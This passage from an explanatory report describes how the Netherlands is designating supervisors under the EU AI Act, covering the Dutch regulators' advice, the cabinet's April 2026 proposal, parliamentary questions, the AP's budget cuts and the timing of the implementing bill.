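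The second letter recommended naming at least the College, for fundamental rights in a broad sense, and the AP, for data protection. The final advice repeated this and asked the government to notify the European Commission that same month. The cabinet later said it had published the list in the autumn of 2024.

By April 2026 the list had six names:

- the College voor de Rechten van de Mens
- the AP
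- the procurator general at the Supreme Court
- the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State
- the board of the Central Appeals Tribunal, which hears social security and civil service cases
- the board of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal

The last four belong to the judicial system. The cabinet explained only that the list follows from Article 77 and the laws that give these bodies their powers. The four are probably included because the AP may not supervise how courts process personal data in their judicial work, which leaves that task to bodies within the judiciary. The longer list is compatible with the advice because the supervisors had written "at least".

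Being on the list has limited value for now, because the Netherlands has not yet appointed the market surveillance authorities that would have to cooperate with these bodies.

Once it does, the AP will be on both sides of that relationship. A market surveillance team asks whether a product meets the AI Act, while a data protection team asks whether an organisation may process people's data as it does. A system can pass the first test and fail the second. If one team reported to the other, it might hesitate to press a disagreement.

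Under the cabinet's proposal, the two kinds of supervision would be separate and equal in rank. One attraction of choosing the AP was that the two could support each other, and separating them makes that harder. The AP was already looking for such mutual benefits in 2024, for example in handling complaints. Someone who complains about emotion recognition at work may not know which law the employer has broken, so the two teams will need a common way to receive complaints even if they decide on them separately.

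## Money, staff and legal powers, and what the government did

The supervisors attached conditions to everything they proposed. In the first letter, they wrote that they would need enough extra money for any role they received under the AI Act. They called this funding a shared interest because the structure they had in mind required so much cooperation.

In their second letter, the RDI and AP placed a stricter condition on money and staff ahead of all their proposals. Supervisors could take on new tasks only if they had enough of both. If the minister adopted any part of the advice, the minister and the supervisors would also have to agree on funding before the supervisors accepted the work. The supervisors could hardly enforce this, since parliament can assign them tasks by law without their consent. Still, an authority with the power to recall AI systems needs staff who can examine them.

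### Funding, ministries and information

The AP and the RDI also asked for money for the fundamental rights authorities and for sector supervisors that would not become market surveillance authorities. The education inspectorate, for example, would need staff for its work with the AP. The Act obliges member states to give their "competent authorities" adequate resources, but that term covers only market surveillance authorities and the bodies that approve outside assessors. The education inspectorate is neither, so its funding would depend entirely on the Dutch government.

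Another condition was that every relevant ministry take part, because several inspectorates work mainly with ministries that did not receive the letters. In the second letter, the supervisors asked for quick clarity on how much each ministry would contribute, to avoid funding gaps.

The cabinet partly met this condition. The state secretary for economic affairs sent the April 2026 letter on behalf of six other ministries as well, including finance, social affairs and health. The education ministry was not one of them, although education is one of the eight areas in Annex III. It may still have been involved in the decision.

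The supervisors also needed a legal basis for sharing information. EU law has rules on cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities, but these rules mostly don't cover sector supervisors. For example, if education inspectors found that a grading program disadvantaged certain pupils, they might not be allowed to share this with the AP until their investigation was finished.

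In the final advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur asked for one broad provision that would let all the supervisors tell each other about incidents, risks and current investigations, while protecting personal data and trade secrets. They noted that AFM and DNB would need special treatment because financial supervision law limits what they may share.

None of the three letters includes a cost estimate. For Annex I, the supervisors said they did not know how many companies they would have to supervise, partly because the product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies in a supply chain. They left the calculation to the feasibility tests, in which Dutch supervisors assess whether they can carry out a proposed law and what they would need to do so.

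This was honest, but it probably weakened the RDI and AP's position, because the government received a detailed proposal for who should do what but no figure to put in a budget. Even a rough range would have made the condition harder for the government to ignore.

The AP made the same general demand in its position paper *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024), published a few weeks before the final advice. It wrote that all the supervisors involved needed enough budget and staff to start on time, and that its own funding was already far behind the pace of digitalisation.

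### What the final advice added

The final advice filled in most of what the interim advices had left open. For the transparency duties, the supervisors considered dividing supervision by Annexes I and III, but preferred a single authority. Many of the systems subject to these duties are not high-risk, such as an image generator or a chatbot that answers residents' questions for a municipality, so a division by annex would still have required another authority for systems outside the annexes.

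The RDI and AP proposed giving these supervisory duties to the AP, with the AFM and DNB responsible for most of them at financial institutions. The AP would have to work closely with the ACM and the media authority CvdM, since both already deal with misleading or harmful content.

For Annex I, the supervisors listed which of the five product authorities would check which products:

| Authority | Products |
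|---|---|
| NVWA | Toys, gas appliances, machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, machines and protective equipment for professionals |
| ILT | Recreational craft, cableways |
| RDI | Radio equipment |
| IGJ | Medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis |

Section B of Annex I covers transport products, such as those for rail and aviation. The Act's requirements do not apply to these products directly. If they ever do, the supervisors want ILT to supervise nearly all of them.

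Some products need approval from an outside assessor before sale, and a notifying authority decides which organisations may do these assessments. The supervisors advised that existing notifying authorities should keep this role. The RDI would support them and also handle applications from assessors that wanted to work only under the AI Act.

The supervisors wanted a legal basis for a general cooperation agreement, which could cover money, staff and the use of each other's research facilities. They also wanted a legal basis for a national secretariat, run by the AP and the RDI, to prepare the Dutch contribution to the European AI Board.

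The RDI and AP also pointed out that the AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from the EU laws on its security. As a result, AI in some infrastructure that those laws treat as critical would not have to meet the high-risk requirements. They asked the ministries to decide with them how to deal with this gap.

### The cabinet's proposal of April 2026

The cabinet took more than 17 months to announce its decision. On 20 April 2026 it sent its letter to parliament and opened a six-week public consultation on the draft implementing act. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote that the cabinet had "largely" adopted the advice, and a comparison with the advice supports this for the division of tasks.

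| Subject | Supervisors' advice | Cabinet's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Annex I products | Five existing product authorities | Same |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI and ILT | Same |
| Credit scoring and insurance pricing | AFM and DNB, with the AP outside finance | Same |
| AI used by the courts | AP, with a reservation | Two judicial officers |
| Other Annex III areas | AP | Same |
| Banned practices | AP, with an exception for the AFM | Same |
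| Transparency duties | AP, with AFM and DNB for finance | Same |
| Single contact point | No explicit proposal | RDI |
| AI supervision within the AP | Separately recognisable | Separate from privacy supervision and equal in rank |
| Cooperation | Agreement open to all supervisors | Compulsory protocol between the appointed authorities |
| Funding | Agreed before supervisors accept the tasks | Still open |

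The proposal has ten market surveillance authorities: the AP, the five product authorities, AFM, DNB and the two judicial officers. The law firm Loyens & Loeff counts eight, apparently because it leaves out the judicial officers. As the single contact point, the RDI would answer questions from the European Commission and from anyone in the Netherlands who did not know which authority to approach.

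The clearest departure from the advice concerns the courts. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise high-risk AI in nearly all of them, including the district courts and the courts of appeal. The president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State would do so for that division. The AP would keep supervision of high-risk AI in democratic processes, which Annex III puts in the same area as the administration of justice.

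This change makes sense, since the AP regularly has to defend its decisions before the courts whose AI it would otherwise have supervised. But neither officer has experience with product law, and a lack of such experience was one of the supervisors' reasons for not appointing the education inspectorate. The president of the division would also be supervising AI in the institution he or she leads.

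The draft act would give the authorities the powers they lacked. According to Loyens & Loeff, they could impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum, order corrections, suspend or prohibit the use of a system, have it withdrawn from the market and issue public warnings. The cabinet did not add requirements for companies beyond those in the AI Act.

The draft only partly meets the supervisors' condition on cooperation. They had wanted an agreement that included the other inspectorates, but the compulsory protocol on sharing information and interpreting the Act's main concepts would cover only the appointed authorities.

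The cabinet also said that the authorities would run a single sandbox for all sectors. They would offer legal and technical advice, but no computing facilities or data, and could not suspend any rules. The VVD later asked whether the whole of the Netherlands could become a sandbox. Under these terms, that would have made little difference to companies seeking an exemption.

### Was the delay worth it?

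In the April letter, the cabinet justified the delay by saying that the design needed care and had to suit the way the supervisors wanted to work. It also expected the EU to postpone some of the Act's deadlines.

On 16 March 2026, five weeks before the letter, the AP urged the newly formed government to speed up implementation of the AI Act, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). In its half-yearly report on AI and algorithms, the AP wrote that the risks of AI had increased and that it was "concerned about the lack of progress in the design of supervision". As the main candidate for the work, the AP had an interest in a quick decision, but it was right about the timetable, since the deadline for appointing authorities had passed more than seven months earlier.

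The cabinet had the complete advice nine months before the deadline and adopted most of it, which weakens its defence of the delay. Drafting the powers, the arrangements for the courts and the separation within the AP took work, and from November 2025 the cabinet also had to allow for proposed changes to the Act. But these tasks do not obviously explain all of the delay, especially as the cabinet had left the cost of supervision to be settled later.

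### Questions from parliament

*Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, from the lower house's committee on digital affairs (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken), contains five parties' written questions to the cabinet about the letter. The VVD asked whether the Netherlands risked an infringement procedure from the European Commission. PRO saw a pattern of late implementation of digital laws and asked where the cabinet had departed from the advice and whether the supervisors could accept the result.

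Much of the discussion was about keeping ten authorities consistent. D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervision agendas. The CDA asked how companies and citizens would find the right authority, and JA21 asked which authority would lead when powers overlapped.

The cabinet had already given part of the answer in its letter. The RDI would be the contact point for people, and the AP and the RDI would together promote a uniform interpretation and enable joint investigations. The draft act adds the compulsory protocol. None of this gives either coordinator the power to settle a disagreement, so JA21's question is the hardest to answer from the proposal.

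Having ten authorities creates less risk of inconsistency than it might seem, because the AP alone would supervise most of Annex III and the product authorities already divide their work by product. The authorities are most likely to disagree over questions that all ten face, such as whether software counts as an AI system, and over systems used in several fields. For example, if the AP and the AFM took different views of the same chatbot, its provider might have to change it for banks but not for other customers.

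The parties also worried about money. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect supervisors to take on the new work without higher costs, and feared that the AP would have to choose between its tasks. The CDA asked how the cabinet would avoid giving supervisors legal duties that they lacked the money or specialists to carry out. JA21 added that people with AI expertise were scarce, a problem that a larger budget would only partly solve.

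### The AP's budget and the missing money for the AI Act

The cabinet did not name an amount in the April letter. It wrote that the new tasks might require extra money, or that the authorities might have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. The budget that the government presented in September 2026 makes such a shift difficult for the AP.

| Year | AP's general budget |
|---|---|
| 2026 | €59.9 million |
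| 2027 | €56.8 million |
| 2030 | €49.4 million |

*Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP's budget for 2027 is €3.1 million below that of 2026, and that by 2030 it would be about 18% below the 2026 level. The 2027 cut is €3.8 million smaller than the government had announced a year earlier. The AP estimates that it needs €100 million, roughly twice its budget, though this may be high because supervisors rarely understate their needs.

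These figures cover the whole AP, including its work on privacy complaints and data breaches, so they do not show how much it would have for the AI Act. The government could cut the general budget and still fund AI supervision separately. Without separate money, the AP would have to take staff from privacy work, where it already struggles to deal with complaints on time. The draft act also separates the two kinds of staff, which would make it harder for one group to cover a shortage in the other.

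In an amended motion of 17 November 2026, the members of parliament El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels noted that the government had still not reserved any funds from 2028 to equip the authorities for supervising AI and monitoring its effects on fundamental rights (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*). They pointed out that the Act requires adequate resources. They asked the government to work out what the supervision needed and to inform parliament before the Spring Memorandum of 2027, the yearly revision of the budget.

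The motion is modest because it would not itself reserve any money. Three years after the supervisors first wrote to ask for enough resources, members of parliament were still asking how much would be enough.

### Where the bill stands

The public consultation ran until around the start of June 2026. In it, the NVB objected to the AP's role in supervising banks' recruitment software. Alongside the consultation, the cabinet planned feasibility tests by all the intended authorities and reviews by bodies including the Council for the Judiciary and the advisory board on regulatory burden. The feasibility tests matter most for the funding, because they require the authorities to work out what the new tasks would cost.

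After that, the cabinet must approve a revised bill and send it to the Council of State for advice. It can then submit the bill to parliament, but only once it has found all the money for it. Both chambers must pass the bill before the authorities receive their powers.

The funding rule is sensible because it should prevent the unfunded tasks that the supervisors and the CDA feared, but it also means that a lack of money can delay the legal powers. Because no money is reserved from 2028 onwards, the bill is unlikely to reach parliament before the spring of 2027 unless the cabinet finds the money sooner. This fits press reports that the act will not arrive until 2027, and makes late 2027 more likely than early 2027.

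### What the postponement changes

As the cabinet had expected, the requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as education, employment and benefits were postponed, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). If parliament passes the implementing act in 2027, the AP could still have its powers before they take effect.

The AP must recruit specialists and set up a separate department, and it would have little time to do so. It can hardly offer permanent jobs without reserved funding. The new requirements would begin in December 2027, and 2028 is the first year without funding.

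The AP has already started some of the preparation. In August 2026 it advised public bodies and companies that provide public services to practise the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which they examine how a high-risk system could harm people before using it. They will have to report the results to the supervisor. The AP published guidance and invited organisations to join a pilot, in which it comments on their approach. It can run the pilot without new powers because participation is voluntary.

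The postponement does not cover the rules that already apply. The bans still have no Dutch supervisor, and neither do the transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the European Commission began enforcing the Act (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). If a Dutch company sells municipalities a chatbot that poses as a human official, the AP can explain the rules to the company but cannot yet fine it under the AI Act.
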